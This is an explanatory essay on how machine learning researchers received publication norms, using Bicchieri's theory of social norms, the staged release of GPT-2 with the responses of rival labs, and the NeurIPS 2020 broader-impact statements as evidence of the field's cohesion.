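# How machine learning researchers received publication norms, and what that shows about the field's cohesion

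## How machine learning publishes, and what makes a norm binding

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which computer systems learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its researchers share their papers early and mostly for free, usually with the code and often with the trained system. A publication norm is a shared expectation about what researchers publish, when, and with what precautions, and for a long time the main norm in machine learning was openness. Between 2019 and 2021, three organisations asked researchers to weigh possible harm too. In February 2019 the company OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2, which it released in stages, smallest version first, until November. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, began to require a statement of each paper's broader impact on society (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues,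 *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, 2021). In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, universities and civil-society groups, published recommendations on how to handle research that others could misuse.

None of these initiatives had legal force, and almost nobody in machine learning can stop anyone else from publishing. The initiatives' effect therefore depended on what researchers said about them and did in response.

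### How the field shares its work

A machine learning paper usually appears first as a preprint, a version that its authors post online before any referee has approved it. Most preprints go to arXiv, a free archive started in 1991. Its moderators check that a paper is on topic and looks like research, but not whether it is right or safe. Other researchers may build on a preprint within days, and NeurIPS lets authors post a paper while its referees are still reviewing it.

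Careers in machine learning depend largely on papers at a few big annual conferences, rather than on journal articles as in many other sciences. The main ones are NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and, for research on language, the meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes how ICML divides the work. Reviewers read and evaluate the papers. Area chairs recruit and manage the reviewers, lead the discussion of each paper and recommend a decision. Ethics reviewers separately assess papers that someone has flagged for ethical concerns, and programme chairs oversee the whole process. Many reviewers serve because ICML requires qualified authors to review in return for submitting. The people who would have to enforce a publication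 norm at a conference are therefore largely those whose papers it would constrain. Programme chairs usually serve for one edition, so they are seldom still in office when the effects of the rules they write become clear.

Machine learning conferences receive many submissions, and the number is growing quickly. NeurIPS received 9,467 in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). For 2026, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) gives 30,709, a figure it takes from the Japanese research institute RIKEN. NeurIPS submissions grew by roughly 40% a year in the five years up to 2020, according to Beygelzimer and colleagues, then by an average of about 18% a year from 2020 to 2025, and by 42% from 2025 to 2026. Other conferences have grown at a similar rate or faster. ICLR had about 490 submissions in 2017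 and 19,525 in 2026, and *Change the Funnel* expects more than 60,000 for 2027. AAAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence, received 42,024 submissions to its 2027 main track, up 77.5% in a year, according to a third-party count that the reporter 张 (2026) cites in *高分拒，低分录？*.

The submissions to ICML 2026 had 76,159 authors. When the conference opened in Seoul that July, ICML (2026) reported 20,456 people attending in person, compared with 2,429 in Sydney nine years earlier. Researchers also have less in common than they once did. The chairs of NeurIPS 2025 describe newcomers with backgrounds "ranging from statistical physics to psychology", and they had to recruit many area chairs who had never done the job at NeurIPS.

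A field's size affects its norms because members of a small field can learn what is expected by watching each other, and can remember who misbehaved. Among 76,000 authors, most are strangers. Organisers seem to respond by relying more on formal controls. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) examines how well different ways of keeping order work as a group grows. It reviews ten years of ICLR policy documents and finds that as submissions rose, the policies shifted from feedback and monitoring towards admission control and sanctions. For 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 submissions, and CVPR, the main computer vision conference, allows 25.

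Growth also complicates a conference's most obvious penalty, rejecting a paper. NeurIPS twice tested the consistency of its reviewing, the second time after submissions had grown more than fivefold. *Predicting the scale limits* notes that both times, an independent second set of reviewers would have changed roughly half of the list of accepted papers. Authors whose papers are rejected under these conditions will tend to blame bad luck, so programme chairs who want rejection to deter people from breaking a norm have to say when a broken norm was the reason.

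Researchers share code and trained models outside this system. They post code on sites such as GitHub, and many post model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, on sites such as Hugging Face. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and modify it, including by training away precautions its makers built in. Downloading the weights also avoids the work of rebuilding the model from a paper, which can take skill, data and a great deal of computing. The makers cannot take the model back, because deleting the original file does not affect the copies.

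A conference controls credit but has very little control over access. If NeurIPS rejects a paper because it could help forgers, the authors lose a line on their CVs, but the preprint stays on arXiv and the weights stay wherever the authors put them. An editor in a field without preprints could at least have delayed the result. In machine learning, a norm meant to prevent misuse has to influence the decisions people make in university groups and companies before they submit a paper.

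### What a norm is

A practice can be widespread without being a norm, so its disappearance doesn't always mean that a norm was weak. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* uses "norms" to mean a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, and adds that social sanctions and pressure typically sustain the resulting behaviour. This definition is sound, but it describes the group from outside. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri starts from what each member believes, and her account is more useful here because it specifies which beliefs must be present for a norm to work.

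On that account, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough of its members know that the rule exists and prefer to follow it on two conditions. The first is an empirical expectation, the belief that enough other people follow the rule. The second is a normative expectation, the belief that enough other people think they ought to follow it and may be ready to penalise them if they do not. A review of *Norms in the Wild*, one of her later books, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sums up the common core of her view as a "conditional preference to conform". A person who would keep a promise even if everyone else broke theirs has a moral conviction, which is probably rarer in a competitive field than a conditional preference.

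Suppose a doctoral student has trained a model that writes convincing fake product reviews and could post the weights tonight. There is talk of a norm of testing such models for misuse first, and the student would prefer to do so if others do. But three other groups have posted similar models this year without testing them, and nobody complained. The student therefore expects neither that others will test their models nor that anyone will object to skipping the test, and posts the weights. Seeing the next few groups hold off would be enough to change the student's decision, even if the student's values stayed the same.

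Bicchieri claims that norms matter most where private and common interests conflict, and that a norm turns such a situation into one of coordination, in which each person wants to do what the others do. In an example with invented payoffs, two laboratories each have a new model and must choose between posting the weights at once and spending three months on checks. If both check, each gets 2. If both post, each gets 1. If one posts while the other checks, the one that posts takes all the attention and gets 3, and the other gets 0. Without a norm, posting is the better choice whatever the other laboratory does, since 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 0, even though both would be better off if both checked than if both posted.

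Now suppose a laboratory that posts while the other is checking incurs a penalty *s*, made up of its staff's own discomfort and whatever other people do to it. If it thinks the other will check with probability *p*, then checking is worth 2*p* to it, and posting is worth (3 − *s*)*p* + (1 − *p*). Checking is the better choice when *p* is greater than 1/*s*. If *s* is 2, a laboratory needs to think it more likely than not that its rival will check. If *s* is 4, any probability above one in four is enough. If *s* is 1 or less, no degree of trust is enough, and if *p* is zero no penalty helps, because the penalty falls only on those who break a norm that others are keeping. Within limits, then, heavier penalties can make up for weaker confidence in other people, but a publication norm with neither is unlikely to hold.

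From here on, a binding norm means one that members follow even when it puts them at some disadvantage, because they expect others to follow it and to penalise those who do not. Bicchieri's slightly broader definition also covers people who fear no penalty but conform because they accept that others are entitled to expect it. The narrower definition suits a field where much of the credit for a result comes from being first, which gives researchers a strong incentive to break a norm that rests on good will alone.

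Several kinds of regular behaviour resemble norms but are not norms. Many researchers put a diagram of their method on the first page of a paper, but this is only a habit. Nobody would reproach a colleague who moved the diagram to page three, so there is no normative expectation behind it. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, also distinguishes norms from conventions, such as driving on the right, which people follow because they benefit from doing what everyone else does.

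Some rules are written down but not widely followed. AAAI lets reviewers use AI tools to polish their wording but forbids using them to write a review. 张 reports that in October 2026 a researcher who said they were reviewing for both AAAI and ICLR estimated on Reddit that about half of the reviews they had seen were entirely machine-written or machine-edited. This evidence is weak, because it is one person's impression, the person admitted to having no firm proof, and some of the editing may have been permitted. If the estimate were roughly right, though, AAAI would have a rule but not a norm, since reviewers would have little reason to believe that others follow it.

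Following a norm is hardest to distinguish from self-interest when both lead to the same behavior. A company that sells access to a model has a good commercial reason to keep the weights to itself. If it also cites safety, an outsider who sees only that the weights are unavailable cannot tell whether the company is acting for commercial reasons, for safety, or for both. It would help to know whether the company still withholds work when it has no commercial reason to, for example when withholding loses it money or publishing would cost it nothing.

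### Compliance, endorsement and sanction

Describing researchers as "accepting" or "rejecting" a norm conflates compliance, endorsement and sanctions, which can vary independently. Compliance means following the norm, and endorsement means believing that it is right. A sanction is a penalty imposed on someone for breaking the norm, from a sharp remark to the rejection of a paper.

Suppose a theorist proves how fast a certain optimisation method converges, and the conference demands a paragraph on the societal consequences of the work. The theorist thinks this is absurd for a theorem, but writes four vague sentences and submits. The theorist has complied without endorsing the rule, and how strongly that suggests a binding norm depends on how much the theorist gave up to comply. Four sentences take ten minutes to write, so they are weak evidence. If the same theorist had delayed the paper by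 half a year for a rule they thought absurd, that would be strong evidence, in a way stronger than the same delay by someone who supported the rule, because only other people's expectations could explain it.

In the reverse case, a researcher sincerely believes that people should test models for misuse before release, but posts new weights untested because a rival group is about to post something similar. On Bicchieri's account, we should expect this of someone who prefers to follow the norm only if others do, and who believes they won't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Norms* makes the general point that people's normative beliefs and behaviour agree only where a conditional preference to conform goes together with the belief that others will conform. A survey of the field would correctly record this researcher as a supporter of the norm, even though a count of releases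 would correctly record a defection, so high support in a survey cannot settle whether a norm binds.

Researchers may also enforce a norm they don't endorse. A reviewer may mark a paper down for lacking a statement that the reviewer privately considers pointless, because the instructions mention it and the area chair might ask. Perhaps more often, a norm has wide support but no one is willing to enforce it. A junior researcher who believes in the norm may see a famous laboratory break it and keep quiet, because criticism takes time and may make enemies, while the benefit goes to everybody.

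The field's institutions can impose penalties. In 2025 NeurIPS allowed its chairs to withhold reviews from authors who had not delivered their own reviews on time, and it reversed decisions on papers in 11 cases where a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. Under the following year's rules, falsely declaring a conflict of interest to influence who reviews a paper may lead to rejection without review (NeurIPS, 2026). Eleven cases among 21,575 submissions is about one in 2,000, which might mean that few reviewers were negligent or that the chairs confirmed few of the cases. All these penalties concern conduct inside the review process, where organisers can see what happens. Harm that may follow from a published model is much harder for them to observe, let alone attribute.

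### Cohesion, and the signs of a binding norm

Cohesion is a community's capacity to agree on a norm and hold its members to it. A community lacks cohesion if it agrees on norms but has no means or will to enforce them, or if it has strict referees but no agreement on what they should enforce. The failure of one norm does not prove a lack of cohesion, because the members may have considered the norm and found it a bad one.

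Whether a norm is binding also depends on the community. Bicchieri calls the people whose conduct and opinions influence a person's choice that person's reference network. A doctoral student's network may consist of a supervisor, some fellow students and the anonymous reviewers at two conferences. The network of someone who heads a company's research division may consist of the heads of a few rival divisions. Machine learning contains many such networks, and a norm could bind in one while people in another have barely heard of it.

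Expectations are hard to observe directly, but a binding norm should have visible effects on what people do. The first sign to look for is someone giving up priority, publicity, revenue or a good deal of time to keep to the norm. Compliance that requires little sacrifice is compatible with almost any explanation. The sacrifice must also be a net loss, because a choice that requires giving something up may benefit the person or organization in another way, as with the company that sells access to its model.

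A binding norm should also survive some loosening of the formal rule. If a conference makes a required section optional and most authors still write it, something other than the requirement was motivating them. That could be habit rather than a norm. Newcomers' behaviour can help tell the two apart, since they have not had time to form the habit. A collapse in compliance is less informative. Relaxing a rule signals that organisers care less about it, which may lower the expectations on which the norm depends. The collapse could therefore mean that there never was a norm, or that the change undid a young one.

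The third sign is that defectors are penalized. If everybody keeps to a norm, there is nobody to punish, so the absence of sanctions counts against a norm only where people knew of violations and let them pass. Criticism counts as a sanction if its target loses something, such as reputation, recruits or invitations. A day of complaints on social media may not have that effect, and may even bring a paper more readers. The critics' objection also matters. When researchers attack a colleague for withholding a model, this is evidence that the field can sanction its members, though in this case they are enforcing openness rather than restraint.

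Finally, one would expect rivals to copy a binding norm. If competitors adopt a laboratory's or conference's precaution without being obliged to, they presumably believe either that it is right or that others will now expect it of them. The penalty for negligent reviewers spread to NeurIPS this way; the chairs describe it as in line with what CVPR and other sister conferences had already adopted. That was an easy case, since every conference needs reviewers and gains from disciplining them, whereas a laboratory that copies a rival's decision to delay a release gives something up. Imitation is the strongest evidence of a binding norm when the imitator had a reason to do the opposite and when the imitation continues after the first mover has stopped.

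## Setting a norm by example: the staged release of GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, explained why, and hoped that teams who built similar models would do the same, since it could not force them to. At least eight teams had to decide whether to hold back such a model by the end of that year. Their decisions give a fair amount of evidence about whether rivals imitated OpenAI and whether defectors were penalized, which are two signs of a binding norm.

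### What OpenAI withheld, and why

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, adjusting its weights slightly after each prediction. The model generates text by repeatedly adding a likely next word to an opening passage. Its largest version had 1.5 billion weights, compared with 117 million in OpenAI's previous model. The method had barely changed, but the output was far more coherent. In the best-known sample, OpenAI's staff wrote two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued them as a plausible news report that quoted a named biologist from the University of La Paz.

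OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 on 14 February. OpenAI released the smallest of the model's four versions, code for generating text with it, and a technical paper. It withheld the weights of the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI said it was worried that people would use the model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as misleading news articles or fake posts on social media. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

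*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, reconstructs how OpenAI decided on a staged release, drawing on 42 interviews with people in AI research. Staff had been trying the model out during 2018, and some colleagues urged them not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. A senior staff member whom Shevlane calls Cameron remembered sitting in an airport around the turn of the year, generating fake news about Brexit and being alarmed at how good it was.

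Cameron also gave reasons that had little to do with the harm GPT-2 itself might do. OpenAI's staff thought that progress would keep speeding up, and that a field with no practice at holding work back would fail to do it when it mattered. They also expected competition from Google, whose researchers had listed generating long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a related model in January 2019. Staff assumed that Google would release its work as usual, and they wanted to set the terms of the discussion first.

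In its February announcement, OpenAI gave no schedule and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It began to speak of "staged release" in May, when it revised the announcement and published the second model. OpenAI planned to release a small version, watch what people did with it, and use what it learned to decide about the next one. By its later count, the February version had 124 million weights, the May version 355 million, the August version 774 million and the November version 1.5 billion.

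In May the company also began to offer larger versions to selected outsiders. By August it had four partners. Cornell University was studying how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was testing the model for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was working on detecting machine-written text. According to the final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), partners signed a non-commercial agreement to receive the model, used a secure interface to generate text from it, or both.

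### What OpenAI learned about misuse

The Cornell team found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had first chosen among GPT-2's samples, to imitate how a propaganda office would work, so the figure reflects a person using GPT-2 rather than GPT-2 alone. That is probably the more realistic threat, but it still requires staff.

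Detecting machine-written text looked hard. In its six-month post, OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. On a site that receives a million human-written posts a day, a detector that misjudges 5% of them would wrongly flag 50,000 as machine-written. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would flag 1,000.

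When OpenAI released the largest model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Its staff had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. This is modest evidence that the model was harmless, because the public had only the smaller versions for most of those nine months, and observers don't notice a successful disinformation campaign. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. Still, if the 774-million-parameter version had set off a wave of fake news, somebody would probably have noticed.

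These findings were only part of the reason for the last release, on 5 November. OpenAI's accompanying post, *GPT-2* (2019), acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, and explained that the company had stuck to its plan in order to give the field a complete test case. By then anyone could get similar models elsewhere, and Cameron told Shevlane that their spread had contributed to the decision.

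### What the critics said

Much of the field disliked the decision. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that the response from academic language researchers was largely negative. Howard had co-founded the research and teaching group fast.ai and helped develop some of the techniques behind models like GPT-2.

Many of these researchers thought GPT-2 was too ordinary to withhold. One, whom Shevlane quotes, noted that it had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points, and added, "So it's dangerous now." The points are units of perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has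 a perplexity of 10, the same as if it were choosing at random among ten words. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 lowered the record from 18.3 to 17.48, an improvement of less than 5%.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered the critics with a different test in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient. In the LAMBADA test, a model must predict a word that can be guessed only by keeping track of a long passage. GPT-2 cut perplexity on the test from 99 to 8.6, while humans score between about 1 and 2. Zelikman agreed with the critics that the algorithm was not new and that the improvement came from more data and computing power. But the critics were judging GPT-2 by the standard they use for papers, which was a poor guide to risk because a disinformation campaign would benefit from coherent paragraphs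 whether or not the algorithm behind them was original.

They had a better point about how machine learning progresses. Shevlane argues that advances build up over many small papers, so hardly any single paper looks like the one that made something dangerous possible. Under a norm of holding back dangerous work, someone has to say where the danger begins, and any line will look arbitrary to people working close to it.

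Others thought OpenAI wanted publicity. It had given journalists access to the full model before other scientists, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained of headlines about a robot apocalypse. In 2019 the company was also raising capital and moving away from being a non-profit. Shevlane adds that the suspicion would have arisen anyway, because a powerful new capability brings both risk and scientific credit, so a laboratory that warns about its own model also sounds to colleagues as if it is boasting. University researchers already resented the attention that company laboratories received.

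In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University who had been an intern at OpenAI in 2017, granted that the company sought press coverage and gained from it, and that outsiders could not rule out a selfish motive. He also pointed out that OpenAI had published hundreds of unselected samples and stated how many attempts each showcased sample had taken, which few papers did. Cameron's account suggests that the critics were right that OpenAI wanted attention. But anyone trying to set a norm by example also needs attention, since an example that nobody notices cannot change what people expect of each other. The press campaign therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI was acting selfishly or trying to set a norm.

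Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, responded to such doubts by telling the magazine that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was producing one.

The complaint about access was more serious, because it concerned the purpose of the experiment. EFF asked OpenAI to give academics the full model, arguing that independent researchers could not otherwise study the risks or look for remedies. It also worried about the existing norm of openness. Companies have commercial reasons to keep data and code to themselves, and that norm is one of the few pressures on them to publish. If a respected laboratory broke it and suffered no harm, others might follow for worse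 reasons. In Bicchieri's terms, EFF feared that OpenAI would weaken people's belief that others share their work, which their own willingness to share depends on.

OpenAI's partnerships did little to address this, and limiting academics' access led some of them to build competing models. Rowan Zellers, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Shevlane that the programme let his group query a version of GPT-2, though not the largest, through a demonstration page. They could not have the weights or change how the model chose its words, which they needed to do to study how a forger might evade detection, so they built their own model. Two students at Brown University who later published a full replication had also started out wanting to study GPT-2.

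One doctoral student conceded to Shevlane that although sharing a model lets the whole field find out what it can do, the field may discover that people can misuse it only when it is too late. Four partners were too few to study the model as thoroughly as the whole field could, but a group of thousands could hardly have kept the weights from leaking.

Another group argued that withholding was futile because others would rebuild the model. Howard estimated that this would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. The previous model had needed eight graphics processors for a month, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so training it in a month would take 80. That meant renting ten servers with eight processors each, at $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, per server. A patient team could instead buy eight processors for around $20,000 and train the model over ten months.

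Howard concluded from the sum that the field would have at least a couple of months to prepare. But a government intent on swinging an election could easily find $100,000, so the delay would mainly hold back people with less money, including those who might build defences. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate such models without anyone's permission. Shevlane estimates that a model as good as the largest GPT-2 took between four and seven months to become freely available. That was longer than the boldest critics had predicted, but less than the nine months OpenAI took to release its own.

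EFF also objected that the company had not shown its reasoning. The February post listed risks in bullet points but did not rigorously assess them. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Under that practice, someone who finds a flaw keeps quiet until the manufacturer has fixed it. EFF replied that persuasive fake text has no manufacturer to notify, no fix to wait for and no date after which disclosure becomes safe. Howard used the same analogy to defend OpenAI, because people in computer security also condemn those who publish an attack without warning. Which of them is right depends on whether anyone can make use of the warning. In 2019 researchers could at least work on detectors, and several did.

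EFF was right that the assessment was missing. Cameron recalled a colleague pointing out in April that the policy team was nowhere near having the research it needed to decide about the larger models. Most of the evidence in the August and November reports dates from after the decision it was supposed to justify. The decision could still have been right, since one may pause to find out more, but researchers in February had only OpenAI's word to go on.

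### The case for caution

Few of OpenAI's defenders claimed to know that GPT-2 was dangerous. Zelikman came closest in his essay for The Gradient, where he warned of "astroturfing", or faking popular support, by posting thousands of short comments that all read differently. But he also expected someone to put a working copy online within months. He wanted the field to debate a low-stakes case so that it would have some guidelines when the stakes rose, and he wanted legislators to take notice.

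Lowe was unsure whether GPT-2 deserved such care, but he was sure that the conversation was overdue. He noted that some companies had teams that reviewed research before release, but that nobody outside knew what standards they applied. He proposed a workshop at a large conference and a safety checklist for authors to consult before releasing their work. He was particularly disappointed by the sarcasm of famous researchers, because students who see a well-known figure mock a lab for holding back a model tend to adopt the attitude without examining it.

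Practising restraint on a harmless model could backfire, because if OpenAI warned of danger and nothing happened, people might take the next warning less seriously. But a field that waits for an undeniably dangerous model before discussing restraint will have to discuss it in a hurry. Neither side had evidence about which effect would be larger, and much of the argument about GPT-2 was about later models.

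People could also approve of the decision but dislike how OpenAI made it. One researcher tweeted that the company was right to withhold the larger model but had explained its reasons badly and to the wrong audience. Counting angry posts would therefore overstate the opposition to restraint, and Twitter posts were not a fair sample of the field.

### What other teams did with comparable models

The decisions of teams that had such models of their own are better evidence. Shevlane's thesis and the timeline in OpenAI's six-month post cover ten of these decisions.

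| Date | Team and model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Hugging Face, a conversational system | Promised to release nothing bigger until OpenAI did |
| May 2019 | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI, Grover | Withheld the largest versions from the public but shared them with researchers; released everything in September |
| June 2019 | Connor Leahy, a replication of GPT-2 | Announced a release, then decided against it |
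| June 2019 | Facebook and Harvard, a model for research on detection (1.4 billion weights) | Withheld the weights |
| August 2019 | AI21 Labs, HAIM | Released only a version with 345 million weights |
| August 2019 | Nvidia, Megatron (8.3 billion) | Published the training code, withheld the weights |
| August 2019 | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, OpenGPT-2 (1.5 billion) | Released in full |
| September 2019 | Salesforce, CTRL (1.6 billion) | Released in full |
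| January 2020 | Google, a chatbot (2.6 billion) | Withheld the weights |
| February 2020 | Microsoft, Turing-NLG (17 billion) | Withheld the weights |

Eight teams had to decide what to release while OpenAI was still holding back its largest model, and six of them withheld something, at least for a while. The other two were enough to defeat the purpose of withholding, because anyone who wanted a large model needed only one source. Suppose each team able to build such a model has a 90% chance of following the norm, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold back is 59% with five teams and 12% with twenty. Because a model can get out even when most teams follow the norm, the appearance of OpenGPT-2 does not by itself show that researchers ignored OpenAI's example.

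AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, is the clearest case of complying without agreeing. It wrote that people were exaggerating the risk of fake news, and doubted that anyone could suppress the technology, but it followed OpenAI's lead out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question. Hugging Face also complied, despite its public commitment to open-source AI. One of its staff told Shevlane that it would have been unfair to release a large model after borrowing so much from GPT-2, and that they had expected OpenAI to release its own soon. This courtesy toward a colleague required little sacrifice, and Hugging Face might not have kept it up if OpenAI had delayed indefinitely.

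Grover is more revealing because its makers openly disagreed with OpenAI. The team built it in under two months to write fake news, and readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The same technology could be adapted to detect machine-written articles, and Zellers thought this detector was a good enough defence. He told Shevlane that the greatest danger was in not releasing such models, because researchers then couldn't prepare defences against them. He still kept the largest version off the internet, because he had heard that other language researchers thought it was dangerous and he did not want to "rub people the wrong way".

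This is close to the normative expectation in Bicchieri's account. Zellers took precautions he thought unnecessary because other people thought he should. The precautions were light. He checked applicants mainly by searching for their names online, and the team had published all the code needed to train a similar model. In September, with OpenAI's largest model still unreleased, the team published everything, explaining that several other large models were already public and that one more would do little harm.

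A single argument changed Leahy's mind. Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody talked him out of it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes this as deliberate defiance of OpenAI. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and thought OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. The next day, Clark and two or so colleagues called him and told him more about how propagandists might use the model. After the call, Leahy was better informed but still inclined to publish.

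Then he spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that studies the safety of very advanced AI. The researcher told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little damage, but that AI developers needed to learn to give each other time when one of them was worried, and Leahy could make that harder. He changed his mind at once, because he did not want to become known as the first person to break such a norm. His model turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's, so he gave up less than he would have with a stronger one, but he still gave up a good deal of attention. He also admired the institute, and the same argument probably would not have moved someone who had never heard of it.

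Gokaslan and Cohen, the two Brown students, were not part of a network where anyone was likely to make that argument to them. They had emailed some of the researchers who built GPT-2 for technical advice and received no answer, and they did not consult OpenAI's policy team. On 20 August OpenAI wrote that coordination was "difficult, but possible", and that nobody had yet released a model of the largest size. Two days later Gokaslan and Cohen released one, and used the title of their announcement to tell readers that they could do the same. Their model performed slightly worse than OpenAI's largest and better than its second largest. The students saw their work as a security test. They reasoned that if two students could rebuild GPT-2, an attacker could too, so the public might as well have it. They had used some $500,000 worth of computing time, most of it on unnecessary experiments, and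 Gokaslan thought that a careful person could do it for under $10,000.

Salesforce, a software company, explained its reasons for releasing CTRL more carefully. CTRL let a user choose the style of the text, including that of an online forum for conspiracy theories, so one could no longer object that such models were too hard to steer to be useful to a propagandist. Its developers argued that release would make the work reproducible and help researchers build defences, and that scientists could not control misuse through self-restraint. In a companion paper, three of them placed most of the responsibility on the people who adapt and use a model. Users do shape a model's effects, but that doesn't mean the maker's choice has no effect. As an OpenAI staff member told Shevlane, when training is expensive and adaptation is cheap, the moment before release is the maker's best chance to have any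 influence.

The Salesforce team also consulted the Partnership on AI, whose staff supplied a list of questions about possible consequences. The team answered the questions but kept its answers confidential. According to a staff member at the Partnership, its staff made no recommendation and asked Salesforce to make clear in its paper that it had consulted them, not the Partnership's member organisations. Salesforce broke the norm, but it acted as though it owed somebody an explanation. Whatever the quality of the consultation, a company that felt free to ignore OpenAI's example would hardly have bothered with one.

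The big companies' decisions are harder to interpret. Nvidia and Microsoft withheld the weights of models much larger than GPT-2. Cameron claims they did so because of the controversy, but he worked for OpenAI and had reason to think its example was influential. Shevlane could not get interviews with the people who built these models. Google did give a reason, writing that it was still weighing risks and benefits and was concerned about safety and bias. Google and Microsoft also withheld models after OpenAI had released GPT-2 in full, so they were not merely following its schedule.

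But a company may have many reasons for keeping an expensive model to itself. Nvidia makes the processors used to train such models, so it had good reason to publish code that would encourage others to train more of them, and little reason to give away the trained model. Gokaslan thought a high-school student could train one with Nvidia's code and enough money. Facebook's Pluribus, a program that plays poker better than professionals, is a more persuasive example, though it isn't a language model, because Facebook had no poker business to protect. Facebook reportedly withheld the program in July 2019 because people could have used it to cheat online, but nobody seems to have connected that decision with GPT-2.

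### Penalties for releasing, and for withholding

Shevlane's account mentions no penalty for Salesforce or the Brown students. No conference turned them away for releasing their models. One reader's comment on the OpenGPT-2 post mocked the students' claim that anyone could do the same without half a million dollars to spare. OpenAI tried to persuade Leahy not to publish, but it did not threaten him and had nothing to threaten him with. When Leahy first announced that he would publish, most people who responded encouraged him.

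In the two-laboratory example above, a laboratory does better by checking only if the penalty for breaking the norm is greater than 1. For a student in 2019, the penalty was close to zero and the reward for breaking the norm had risen. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had made GPT-2 seem mysterious and frightening, which made it far more attractive to copy. He suspected that the same aura would deter established researchers with reputations to lose. OpenAI's warning may therefore have tempted outsiders to break the norm, even though it made it easier for companies to follow.

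Google's cloud-computing business made defiance even easier. It wanted people to train large models on its processors, so it gave free computing time to Leahy, worth about $43,000 by his estimate, and to Gokaslan and Cohen. The papers on Grover and CTRL also acknowledge the Google team's help. Months after the cloud business helped students reproduce the model that OpenAI was withholding, another part of Google decided not to release a chatbot.

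Most of the penalties in the episode fell on OpenAI, for departing from openness. Cameron said that staff had known how badly the announcement would go down. Leahy, looking back on his own part in it, described the field's default as "publish everything or we will make fun of you". Senior colleagues ridiculed the company for withholding part of its work, which is a real penalty in a field where researchers depend on each other's esteem.

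Companies mostly feared that releasing a model would bring bad press. Cameron believed that OpenAI had attracted enough attention to change how journalists covered new models, and that companies now had to take this into account. Shevlane suggests that this concern affected companies more than universities because companies employ lawyers and publicists, review papers internally, and can tell researchers not to publish. Even the Google team that supplied the Brown students with computing power seems to have felt the pressure. According to Gokaslan, its head was happy to help but asked the students to release their model quietly, to avoid a news story about Google handing out dangerous computing power.

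## Complying with a rule: the NeurIPS 2020 broader-impact statements

In February 2020 NeurIPS announced that every paper submitted that year had to include a statement of its broader impact on society. NeurIPS could enforce this rule by refusing to publish a paper, whereas OpenAI could only set an example. The rule applied to thousands of researchers who would never train anything like GPT-2, including many who prove theorems. NeurIPS published the statements with the papers, which left an unusually complete record of how researchers responded when asked to think about harm.

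### From a proposal to a requirement

Two years earlier, twelve computer scientists led by Brent Hecht of Northwestern University had proposed something similar in a blog post, which now circulates as a paper by Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021), *It's Time to Do Something*. They complained that computing researchers advertise the benefits of their work and leave out the harms, as if medical researchers described what a treatment cures but not its side effects. They wanted peer reviewers to insist that papers and grant proposals consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", with citations to support what was written. At first, "reasonable" could mean that authors had to address any harm relevant to their paper that the press had widely covered. Reviewers who liked the idea could apply it to the next paper they reviewed and cite the post as justification.

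Hecht put the case in moral terms. According to Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* (2018), he said in a speech that July that his generation could tell its grandchildren one of two things. It could say "we were just doing our jobs", as people in the oil and tobacco industries probably do, or it could say it had taken responsibility for the effects of its innovations.

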